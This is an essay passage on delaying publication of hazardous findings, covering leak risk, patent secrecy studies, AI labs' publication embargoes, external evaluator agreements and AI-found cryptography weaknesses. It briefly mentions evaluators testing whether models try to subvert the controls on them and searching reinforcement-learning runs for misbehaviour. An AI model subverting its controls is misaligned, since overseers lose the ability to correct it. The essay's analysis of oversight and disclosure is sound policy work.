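The evidence that this letter started the Soviet bomb project is thinner than popular accounts sometimes suggest. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. In *David Holloway's Interview*, from the same museum, the historian David Holloway says that in October 1941 a spy had already sent Moscow a British report on how to build a bomb. Soviet officials did nothing with it at first, partly because the head of the secret police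 suspected a trick. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after receiving other information about German work.

Flerov could infer from the missing papers that a secret existed because the silence covered a whole field, but spies supplied much of the secret's content. One delayed paper leaves no visible gap, particularly if the researchers keep publishing other work. Withholding everything on a topic protects the details better but is easier to notice, especially in a field where researchers used to publish freely. An AI company that has never published its training methods reveals little by withholding the latest one.

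### How the risk grows with the circle

Suppose that each person who knows a finding has a chance *p* of leaking it during the embargo, and that these chances are independent. If *n* people know, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| People who know | Chance of a leak if *p* is 0.1% | Chance of a leak if *p* is 1% | Chance of a leak if *p* is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
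| 50 | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | Almost certain |

If 200 people each have a 99% chance of keeping a secret, at least one of them will probably leak it. Lengthening an embargo raises the risk in much the same way as adding people. If 50 people each have a 1% chance of leaking in any 90-day period, the chance of at least one leak is 39% over 90 days and 63% over 180 days.

With 50 such people, *b* from the first section would be about 2 a year, 20 times the figure used there. If the other invented numbers stayed the same, defenders would finish before the secret failed only 46% of the time, down from 83%, even if publication were delayed until they finished.

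People in the same organization don't leak independently. A badly configured server can expose a secret whether five employees know it or 50. Telling a new organization adds another set of computers and perhaps another country's laws, so it may add more risk than telling several more people at an organization that already knows. Finders should therefore count both the people and the organizations they tell.

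The finder also has to weigh this risk against the help that new members bring. If publication waits until the defenders finish, their chance of finishing first is *m*/(*a* + *b* + *m*). Adding a member raises this chance only if it increases *m* by a larger percentage than it increases *a* + *b*. If *a* is 0.3 and a new partner raises *b* from 0.1 to 0.2, *a* + *b* rises by a quarter, so the partner has to speed up the defenders by more than a quarter to improve their chance. But if other people find half of all such flaws every month, *a* is about 8, and the same partner raises *a* + *b* by only about 1%. Secrecy is then hardly worth protecting, and the finder should tell anyone who can help.

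A finding's market value also affects whether an embargo holds. The SharePoint attack earned its finder $100,000 at a contest, and The Record reports that intelligence agencies and military hackers spend millions of dollars on unknown flaws. Someone who sells a flaw has good reason to keep the sale quiet, and so does the buyer, who wants the flaw to stay unpatched. A method for training a better AI model could also be valuable to competitors, and an employee who changes jobs can take it along without copying a file.

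### Why nobody knows the leak rate

The most harmful leaks are the hardest to count. The Meltdown leak was public because a journalist published the story, but if an engineer had sold the details to an intelligence agency in September 2017, there might still be no public record of it. The number of successful embargoes is also unknown, since many end with an ordinary patch that attracts no attention. Judging from famous cases like those above would therefore overestimate how often embargoes fail publicly, and might miss many of the leaks that stay secret.

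Attack records don't settle how often embargoes leak. Bilge and Dumitras could detect attacks that began before disclosure, but an attacker who received a leaked report looks much like one who found the flaw independently. The Linux distributors' list already publishes how long its embargoes last, and it could also record how many ended early and why. That would give a minimum leak rate for one kind of embargo, among people who already know and trust each other. We could infer little from it about secrets shared between governments and AI companies.

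A finder can trace some leaks by giving each recipient a slightly different version of the report. If one version appears in public, the finder can identify the source from its wording or sample code, much as Auriemma recognized his own data in 2012. The risk of being identified may also discourage recipients from passing the report on. But tracing works only if the leaked copy surfaces, and a careful buyer would rewrite the code before using it.

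## What delay costs later research: the evidence from patent law

Even an embargo that nobody breaks slows later research, because it keeps the finding from people who would have built on it. Supporters of immediate publication think this harm is large, and patents offer the best way to measure it. A patent application describes an invention in detail, and governments have changed how long those descriptions stay secret for thousands of inventions at once. Economists can therefore compare what became of similar inventions that were kept secret for different lengths of time.

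### Two kinds of patent secrecy

Until 2000 the US patent office published an application only when it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. It never published applications that failed. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required the office to publish applications filed from 29 November 2000 after 18 months, as most other countries already did. Inventors can opt out if they don't seek patents abroad, and about 15% did so in the first few years. Congress added the opt-out because of fears that early publication would hurt small inventors. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose the 18-month rule.

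The rule limits secrecy that inventors want for commercial reasons, not secrecy meant to prevent harm. But researchers who can't see an invention miss out on the same knowledge whatever the reason for hiding it.

Secrecy orders, by contrast, are meant to prevent harm. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office (USPTO) must keep an application secret if a government agency decides that publishing it would damage national security. An inventor who discloses the invention without permission faces up to two years in prison. The USPTO describes the current procedure in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025).

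| Feature | 18-month rule | Secrecy order |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the delay | Filing the application | An agency's decision that disclosure would damage national security |
| How long it lasts | 18 months | One year, renewable without limit |
| Who knows in the meantime | Patent examiners and anyone the inventor tells | Examiners, the agency and people covered by a permit |
| What can end it early | A request from the inventor, or the grant of the patent | The agency's consent, which the inventor can petition for |
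| Who decides | Congress, though the inventor can opt out | The agency |

Patent office figures published in Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, almost three times as many as the year before.

Defence agencies rarely lift a secrecy order. From 2020 to 2024 they imposed 674 orders and rescinded 81, and in a typical year fewer than one in 300 of the orders in force ended. Every order comes up for renewal each year, but the agency that wanted the secrecy decides whether to continue it. The patent office also forwards inventors' petitions to lift an order to the defence agencies, and it expects only about five petitions a year. Some of these inventions may still be dangerous, but the figures suggest that review dates may not stop a delay from becoming permanent.

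An invention may also have lost its value by the time its secrecy order ends. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the patent office had no record of a patent on any invention released from secrecy in 2018, although inventors may have had little time to obtain one.

### What happened when publication came sooner

Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, estimate that the 1999 Act brought publication forward by about a year and a half. To study the effects, they compared US and European patent applications for the same inventions. The European office had always published applications after 18 months, so the Act changed the treatment of only the US applications. An invention's quality should have affected both of its applications.

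The working-paper version, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), covers 316,563 US applications filed between 1998 and 2003. After the change, later patents cited the US patents 14.7% more often over ten years, relative to their European twins. The average wait for a US patent's first few citations fell by 25–29%. Companies did not cite their own patents significantly more often, which makes sense because they already knew about those inventions.

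This probably understates how much secrecy hinders later research. The European office was already publishing the same inventions at 18 months, so the study measures only the benefit of publishing them again where American inventors were more likely to look. A finding can evidently be public for years without reaching many of the people who could use it.

Earlier publication also seems to have reduced duplicated work. Very similar patents became less alike, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, presumably because they found out sooner that someone else had already invented the same thing. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and Seliger, 2020) used three methods to study the same Act and also found that disclosure reduces duplication.

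Companies also did not make the research cuts that opponents of the Act had feared. Those in fields with slow patent grants gained the most from early publication, and about 16 extra months of acceleration was associated with a 4% rise in research spending. This result is less certain than the citation result because it comes from comparing companies in different fields rather than two patents on the same invention.

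Baruffaldi and Simeth (2020), in *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion*, compared US patents filed in the year before the rule took effect with those filed in the year after, and looked for a jump at the date of the change. Their sample covered about 160,000 inventions with at least one US-based inventor. They estimate that publishing a patent one year sooner increases later citations by 12%.

A patent published earlier has more time to collect citations, so the count could rise even if nobody learned anything. Baruffaldi and Simeth therefore excluded from their strictest count any citation from a patent filed before the cited patent was granted. They also checked whether inventors had rushed to file before the deadline or held back their best ideas afterwards, and found little sign of either.

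Hegde and colleagues' 14.7%, spread over a year and a half to two years, comes to between 7% and 10% a year, not far below Baruffaldi and Simeth's estimate. Both studies depend on the same change in the law, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear.

The findings on who benefits are less consistent. Hegde and colleagues found that patents in distantly related areas became more alike, which suggests that ideas were spreading further. Baruffaldi and Simeth found no clear change in the geographic distance of citations, and slightly more citations came from closely related technologies. Citations rose about twice as much in patents handled by specialist law firms, which are good at searching the patent literature, so part of the increase may reflect better searching by lawyers rather than more learning by inventors.

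Baruffaldi and Simeth's results suggest that publication mostly reaches people who were already watching the field. That would weaken the argument that it reaches defenders nobody thought to warn. A safety researcher who reads new AI papers every morning would benefit from an earlier release, but a hospital running an affected model might not notice it.

### What happened when the government kept inventions secret

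Secrecy orders are a closer match for an embargo on a hazardous finding, because they stop inventors from discussing the work at all. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) studied patents filed between 1982 and 2000 whose secrecy orders the government eventually lifted.

Nobody can cite a secret patent, so the researchers counted new citations to the earlier, public patents that each secret application had cited. They compared these with public patents that an ordinary application had cited instead, matched by age, field and number of citations received so far. If the secret invention would have led to further work, much of that work would probably have cited the earlier patents too, so a shortage of new citations to them is a sign of missing research.

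For orders that lasted more than three years, the average numbers of citations were:

| Period | Earlier patents cited by a secret application | Earlier patents cited by an ordinary application |
|---|---|---|
| Before the secrecy order | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| While the order was in force | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| The next five years | 1.3 | 2.5 |

After adjusting for other differences, de Rassenfosse and colleagues estimate that citations fell by about 40% during the secrecy period. A statistical method designed for counts gives 29%, so the exact size depends on the model. The last row of the table is more worrying because it shows that citations did not catch up after secrecy ended, and the researchers write of a "lost generation" of inventions.

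The fall in citations could mean that inventors in sensitive fields carried on working but stopped applying for patents. To test this, the researchers counted citations from defence contractors, who would know most about secrecy orders, separately from everyone else's. Citations from everyone else fell more, which makes it more likely that research was really lost. The researchers also counted patents with similar wording instead of citations, and found a fall of about a quarter or a half, depending on how similar the wording had to be.

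Orders lasting less than a year had no detectable effect, but they usually added no delay, because the office at the time kept ordinary applications secret until it granted them, typically for about two years. The result therefore doesn't show that short delays are harmless. The study also can't separate the effect of hiding the patent document from the effect of silencing the inventor, so it doesn't show how much research would still take place if a finder announced the main result and withheld only the method.

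### Secrecy during the Second World War

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies a much larger use of the same power. During the Second World War, the US patent office put more than 11,000 applications under secrecy orders, about one in 25 filed. It lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, except those on atomic research.

Officials had chosen important inventions to keep secret, so simply comparing those patents with others would be misleading. Gross instead used differences in how long the secrecy lasted. Because the orders ended on a common date, an application from 1940 could be secret for five years, while one from 1945 might be secret for only months. He compared each year's secret patents with others from the same field and year, then tested whether the gap between them depended on the length of secrecy.

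Across all the patents, longer secrecy did not reduce the chance of a later citation. It did so only among inventors without contracts from the government's wartime research office, whose secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. An effect that appears in only part of a sample deserves some suspicion, but this one has a plausible explanation. Contractors could ask for permission to share secret inventions, particularly with military suppliers, so knowledge may have kept spreading among them. If so, giving vetted researchers early access to a finding can preserve much of the later research that a delay would otherwise prevent.

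The losses were also temporary. Inventions that had been secret for longer received fewer citations from patents filed three or four years later, but the difference faded after that. Gross, like de Rassenfosse and colleagues, thinks a generation of follow-on work was lost rather than whole lines of research. But his citation data start in 1947, so he couldn't observe what happened while the orders were in force.

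Companies with a high share of secret applications in a field were less likely to patent in that field after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small companies and those without government contracts. If AI researchers also moved away from fields where publication is delayed, a count of delayed papers would miss the change. A young academic who expects to wait a year to publish a result may choose a topic she can publish on sooner, because a hash can later prove that she was first but won't help her get a job in the meantime.

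Gross also checked whether secrecy kept inventions out of use. He took 572 new chemical terms from the titles of wartime patents and searched for them in the product catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer. A typical catalogue contained about 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never considered for secrecy. The 1944 and 1946 catalogues contained almost none of the terms from secret patents, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. The catalogues cover only one company, and other firms may have sold products that did the same job, but the result suggests that the secrecy orders delayed sales as well as research.

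The secrecy seems to have prevented public disclosure. New technical terms from secret patents were no more common than other new terms in books or other patents until 1945, when their use jumped. This is better evidence than the broken embargoes in the previous section, because it covers a whole programme and not just the failures that made the news. It can't detect spying, though, because a foreign laboratory that obtained a secret application would have been unlikely to publish the new terms.

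### Lost research and prevented harm

These studies estimate roughly how much later work was lost to secrecy, but none measures how much harm secrecy prevented, such as whether it kept an enemy from developing a weapon. Officials at one wartime agency asked whether an invention had a direct bearing on the war and whether it could be useful to the enemy, but not what American researchers would lose if it were kept secret.

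The gap is awkward because some of the later research is itself the harm that delay is meant to prevent. Economists treat a later invention as a benefit, whoever makes it. If the original finding is a way to attack encryption, some of the later work will be better attacks. A 40% fall in follow-on work could be a success, a failure or a mixture, depending on whose work stopped. De Rassenfosse and colleagues take their result both as a sign that the Invention Secrecy Act does what Congress intended and as a measure of the innovation lost because of it.

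When two companies unknowingly develop the same product, one of them has largely wasted its money. Delaying publication of a hazardous method can waste defenders' effort in the same way, but it also makes attackers repeat the finder's work, which is much of the reason for a delay. Defenders waste the most effort when many groups are close to the same discovery, which is also when secrecy protects least. I therefore think the evidence on duplication counts most strongly against delaying findings that others are about to make anyway.

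### How far the results apply to AI

An 18-month delay is short by patent standards but very long in AI. Anthropic expected rivals to match its Mythos model within a year. If researchers had found a dangerous use of that model and waited 18 months to publish, their paper would have appeared at least six months after rivals were expected to catch up. Most of the windows discussed in earlier sections last only 30 to 90 days, so the important question is how the effect of a delay on later research changes with the speed of the field.

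Baruffaldi and Simeth's estimate gives a starting point. If publishing a year sooner adds 12% to follow-on work, then publishing *T* years later loses a share of roughly

1 − 1.12^(−*kT*)

where *k* is how many times faster the field moves than the patented technologies of 2000. The speeds in the table are invented.

| Length of delay | Work lost at the same speed | Work lost if AI moves 5 times faster | Work lost if AI moves 10 times faster |
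|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 3 months | 3% | 13% | 25% |
| 18 months | 16% | 57% | 82% |

The table shows the assumptions behind different views about delay. For example, someone who thinks a 90-day delay would barely reduce later AI research is assuming that the field builds on new findings at about the pace of ordinary patented technology. The figures are not forecasts, because the formula assumes that losses grow smoothly with time, and the bottom right of the table is far outside the range the patent studies covered.

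Delays also add up when each discovery depends on the last. If five findings each take two months once the previous one is public, researchers reach the fifth after ten months. If everyone waits three months before publishing, they reach it after 22 months. In a field where each step takes two years, the same delays would lengthen a ten-year project by only a year. This is an argument against a general waiting period for AI papers, but a weaker one against delaying an occasional hazardous paper, since a chain of research would rarely include two such delays.

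Because of other differences between patents and AI papers, delay could hinder later research either more or less in AI. A patent owner can legally stop others from using the invention, while anyone can normally use a method from a published AI paper immediately. Publication may therefore help later researchers more in AI, and help attackers more too. But AI researchers talk constantly and move between companies, so news of a withheld method may spread anyway. Most AI delays are also voluntary, and de Rassenfosse and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to secrecy that people choose.

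A delay hinders researchers inside the company that made the finding least, while outside researchers have to wait, as attackers do. If the finding concerns a flaw in a model that will be replaced in six months, a three-month delay halves the time outsiders have to study the flaw before then. Attackers also lose three months, but they may need only a few days with the finished method to do damage, whereas safety researchers may need months to turn it into a defence. Losing a month can therefore hinder safety researchers at least as much as attackers.

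That argument is weaker when defenders can act without knowing the method, as when a company only has to install an update. Delay does the most harm when defenders have to study a finding before they can act, as is the case with many safety findings.

The METR employee's account of working under confidentiality, described earlier, shows first-hand how secrecy can slow AI safety research. But without a comparison group, we can't tell from it how much research was lost.

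AI companies could help economists make a better estimate by recording when they made each finding, when they told outside researchers and when they published. Economists could then compare follow-on work on similar findings with longer and shorter delays. Companies would probably delay the most dangerous results longest, so the comparison would have the same problem Gross faced with wartime patents. Companies could avoid this by taking findings that reviewers consider safe to release either way and choosing at random which to publish after 30 days and which after 90. Researchers could count later papers, but they should also check how soon a working defence appeared, because patent citations don't measure that.

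## Who decides, and whose interest the delay serves

A delay mainly harms outside researchers, while the company that orders it can go on using the finding. The company may be protecting the public, its lead over competitors, its reputation, or all three, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

### Google DeepMind's six-month embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former research scientists, that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit and results that made its Gemini model look worse than others. One current researcher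 said they could not imagine the company now publishing its 2017 work on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind never released some papers and sometimes blocked work on weaknesses in other companies' AI systems because publication might seem "hostile". The Financial Times reported that one such paper concerned ChatGPT. A person close to DeepMind told the newspaper that the company does not block papers on security flaws and publishes them once the affected company has had a chance to respond. DeepMind had done so at least once. Several of the researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data in 2023, and published after 90 days, worked there. Both accounts could be true if the rules became stricter later.

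DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. ITdaily traces the change to the company's 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory. One researcher called a ban on publishing a "career killer", and some researchers left because of it.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that DeepMind used the six months to warn defenders. The embargo was also the same length for every strategic paper, regardless of how long a defence might take to develop. It could still have reduced risk by slowing competitors, which is the reason Anthropic used to give for rarely publishing capability findings. But risk reduction can't explain the reluctance to publish unflattering comparisons, since an attacker gains nothing from learning that Gemini did worse than a rival on a test.

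### Mixed motives at other laboratories

Other leading laboratories have revealed less about the rules for their researchers' papers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety information because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are legitimate, but a reader of a redacted document can't tell which one applies to a missing passage.

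Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 had a public and a private version. In the public one, the company said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two, though still significantly. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read both versions, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

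The difference mattered because companies and governments may act on such figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned this in November. Anthropic had already revealed that AI was speeding up its research, so competitors would have gained little from knowing how unsure it was about the size of the speedup.

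### Safety reports that arrive after the model

In March 2025 Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" without publishing a model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model. A six-page card followed three weeks later, and a longer report appeared in late June (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a promise it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside organizations had taken part in testing.

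Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had tested Gemini 2.5. Google had said in May that the detailed report would come with the final version. The two sides therefore disagreed about when the duty to report began. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name the outside testers and the dates of their tests.

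Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November, so 2.5 Pro was its leading model for about eight months, and the longer report was missing for about three of them. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", and Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's. A company that can decide what counts as a preview or a frontier model can also decide when, or whether, its promise applies.

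Delaying a test report like this is different from delaying a capability finding. If a laboratory withholds a new method of attack, most attackers have to do without it. But attackers can probe a model for weaknesses as soon as it is in use, whether or not the company publishes its test results. The delay mainly affects businesses deciding whether to trust the model with a risky task, and researchers who could check the company's tests.

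Waiting is reasonable on two grounds. A working attack that the company can still block should stay private until the company has added a filter, although the rest of the report needn't wait. A hurried report may also contain mistakes. But Google says its models undergo safety checks during development, so it presumably had some results when it decided to open the preview. It could have published those at the time and added to them later.

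### Who can delay an outside evaluator

Outside evaluators can tell the public what a company hasn't, but only if the company lets them publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the testing contracts in use in November 2025. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Its confidential information included all output from its unreleased models and any results testers got from those models. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it had approved several, including METR's report on GPT-5. But the excerpts set no deadline for its decision, so OpenAI could have delayed a report by not answering.

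The newer agreements give evaluators more freedom. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR researchers access similar to that of its own risk-assessment staff. Sizov (2026), writing in Ukrainian, quotes Anthropic as saying it can't veto METR's publications and can require redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand.

In November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by six people on whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms.

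| Agreement | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Preset categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
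| OpenAI and Transluce | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and what access OpenAI refused |

METR will also look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

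OpenAI can ask its evaluators to delay publication as well as to redact. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls these delays "responsible disclosure periods". A delay makes sense if an evaluator finds a flaw that OpenAI can fix within weeks. But before Project Zero existed, its researchers let software makers choose the publication date, and many fixes took more than six months. The researchers adopted a fixed deadline for that reason. Limiting how long OpenAI can delay publication would reduce the risk of similarly slow fixes.

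Some of the other terms can cause a delay without anyone requesting one. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal, but a slow answer could hold up the finding. Transluce can't publish results about a model that OpenAI uses only internally, so OpenAI also controls whether and when those results can come out. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will still receive Transluce's full findings.

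Critics say the access falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains that only two of the evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

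Anthropic's written terms look better, but it redacted extensively in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason fits both a concern about a dangerous race and a shareholder's concern about competitors.

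METR also states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the assessment, which is much broader than the categories announced in October. The assessment may have begun under an older agreement. If it didn't, the announcement was misleading about METR's freedom to publish.

METR's right to describe the redactions was still useful. In the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could assure readers that it had noted every redaction important to its conclusions. In its November report, METR warned readers that much of the evidence was missing. Readers couldn't check the missing evidence, but they could judge how far each report relied on trust in METR.

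### Laws that limit delay

Some laws now limit how long a company can wait to report a serious incident. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for doing so.

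| Rule | When the company must report | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovering the incident |
| New York | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Learning that the model was involved |

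These deadlines require companies to report to officials, not to publish. Officials can warn other defenders, but California's emergency services office will publish only anonymized yearly summaries. A company that is slow to decide whether something counts as an incident also starts its 72 hours late. Most safety findings aren't incidents. If a laboratory test shows that a model's safeguards are weak but nobody has been harmed yet, the company usually doesn't have to report it under these rules.

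SB 53 deals more directly with late safety reports. A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model, and the largest developers must include their assessments of catastrophic risk. But sharing a model mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. A company might argue that a public preview fits this exception, though the argument would be hard to defend if millions of people were using the model for ordinary work.

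### The government's early access

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the US government examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is closer to compulsory licensing, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models from 12 June until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

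The framework covers models rather than papers, but delaying a model can delay the findings about it. If officials asked OpenAI to postpone a release, its agreement with Transluce would stop Transluce from publishing results about that model in the meantime. Companies could also blame the review for a delay they wanted for commercial reasons. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which makes it hard for outsiders to learn who asked for a particular delay.

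The government has mixed motives too. Its cybersecurity staff can use early access to protect public systems, while its intelligence agencies may want to exploit the same flaws before anyone repairs them. Officials might also want to keep a finding from foreign competitors, even if foreign hospitals and banks need it to defend themselves. Government review therefore reduces the commercial conflict of interest but introduces others.

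### Proposed remedies

One proposal is that anyone who delays a finding should publicly state a reason and an end date. SB 53 already requires something similar for redactions. A company can leave trade secrets and security-sensitive details out of its published documents, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

A company can meet this requirement without revealing its real motive. DeepMind's embargo had a fixed length, and Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions is consistent with both safety and business motives. Requiring companies to say which defenders were using the delay, and how, would help. Journalists or officials could ask those defenders, which would make a false answer easier to expose. However, naming the defenders might sometimes hint at the flaw.

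Another remedy is an outside reviewer who can see the finding and judge whether the delay is justified. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed the social ties and that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. In its spring report, METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had shaped the process, and that the companies had approved which non-public information it could disclose.

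METR published an unwelcome conclusion about Anthropic's warning threshold, so these ties haven't kept it from criticizing the company. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because a reviewer that depends on a company's permission has to consider whether its next report will lead the company to withdraw access. A law could guarantee access and let the reviewer set a publication date. But a government agency acting as the reviewer might share the government's interest in keeping some flaws secret.

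The third proposal is a public log of what each company is holding back. For each finding, the log could give the date of discovery, the general reason for the delay, the date of the next review and eventually the date of publication. With a hash commitment, the company could later prove which finding an entry referred to. Outsiders could then check whether unflattering results are held longer than flattering ones of similar hazard, which would suggest that the company was protecting its reputation.

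However, a log can cause an existence leak. An entry about "a weakness in a widely used cipher" might prompt the search that the delay was meant to prevent. The company could publish only totals, as the US patent office does for secrecy orders. Those totals show that the government rarely lifts an order, but not whether any particular order is justified. A company could also leave embarrassing findings out of the log. To catch this, a reviewer would have to compare the log with internal research records, but OpenAI's current agreements let it refuse requests for further access.

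## The encryption weaknesses found by AI in 2026

AI companies held back three sets of findings about encryption in 2026. The first was about a scheme that nobody used yet, the second was about new standards that people had begun to adopt, and the third was about encryption that protects the internet now.

All three involve public-key cryptography, which people use to sign messages and exchange secret keys. It depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. RSA, one of the older systems, relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve systems rely on a problem about points on a curve. A large quantum computer could solve both, so NIST has been choosing "post-quantum" replacements. Several of these use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

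### HAWK

HAWK, the lattice-based signature scheme described at the start of the first section, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic reports that its Mythos model found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher directing the work knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack.

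The designers had four to eight weeks' notice but could do little with it except check the result. Doubling the key size would restore HAWK's strength, but Anthropic thinks it would also remove much of the scheme's appeal. HAWK also had no users to protect. NIST publishes its candidates so that people will attack them before anyone depends on them, and an earlier candidate, SIKE, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

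A leak or a second discovery would have done little harm for the same reason. Few people could have repeated the work with the same model anyway, since Mythos was still unreleased when the results were published, as the cryptographer Green (2026) noted in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*. The delay had a small downside for research, because other reviewers may have spent those weeks studying key sizes that Anthropic knew were too small. Anthropic had no obvious reason to prolong the delay, since the result was good publicity for its model.

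Publishing immediately would therefore have worked nearly as well. Anthropic recognized that a weakness in encryption already in use would be harder to handle. It wrote in July that researchers should consider how to respond if a model found one with immediate consequences, and that working out a response would require input from academia, government and industry.

### The lattice papers

On 16 November Anthropic gave several outside cryptographers new results about lattices. The most prominent was a way a quantum computer could attack the type of lattice problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's new standards for key exchange and signatures.

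The method has no practical use yet. The cryptographers' statement, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), estimates that it would take well over 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with more than 300 digits, to break even the smallest versions of the standards. The best earlier attacks need far fewer operations and are still far from practical. The new method matters because of how the number of operations it needs grows. If designers enlarged the standards in a certain way, the added protection against quantum computers would be much smaller than people had believed.

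Other results in the collection were reassuring. Anthropic found no attack for ordinary computers that improves on known attacks against any mainstream lattice system. It also strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may give attackers less to exploit.

Nobody had an urgent repair to make, so the two weeks before publication went mainly to checking. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, says that before publishing, Anthropic lowered its estimate of the number of operations the attack needs from about 2^10,000 to about 2^1,000. This comes from Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written summary of his interview with Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet. If the summary is accurate, the attack became much stronger during the review but was still too slow to use. That is a good reason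 to let experts examine such a result before the public has to interpret it.

The reviewers also had advice ready on the day the papers appeared. They recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the older systems. They advised people adopting the new standards to choose the highest security level they could support and design systems so that one scheme can quickly replace another. They also encouraged hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both.

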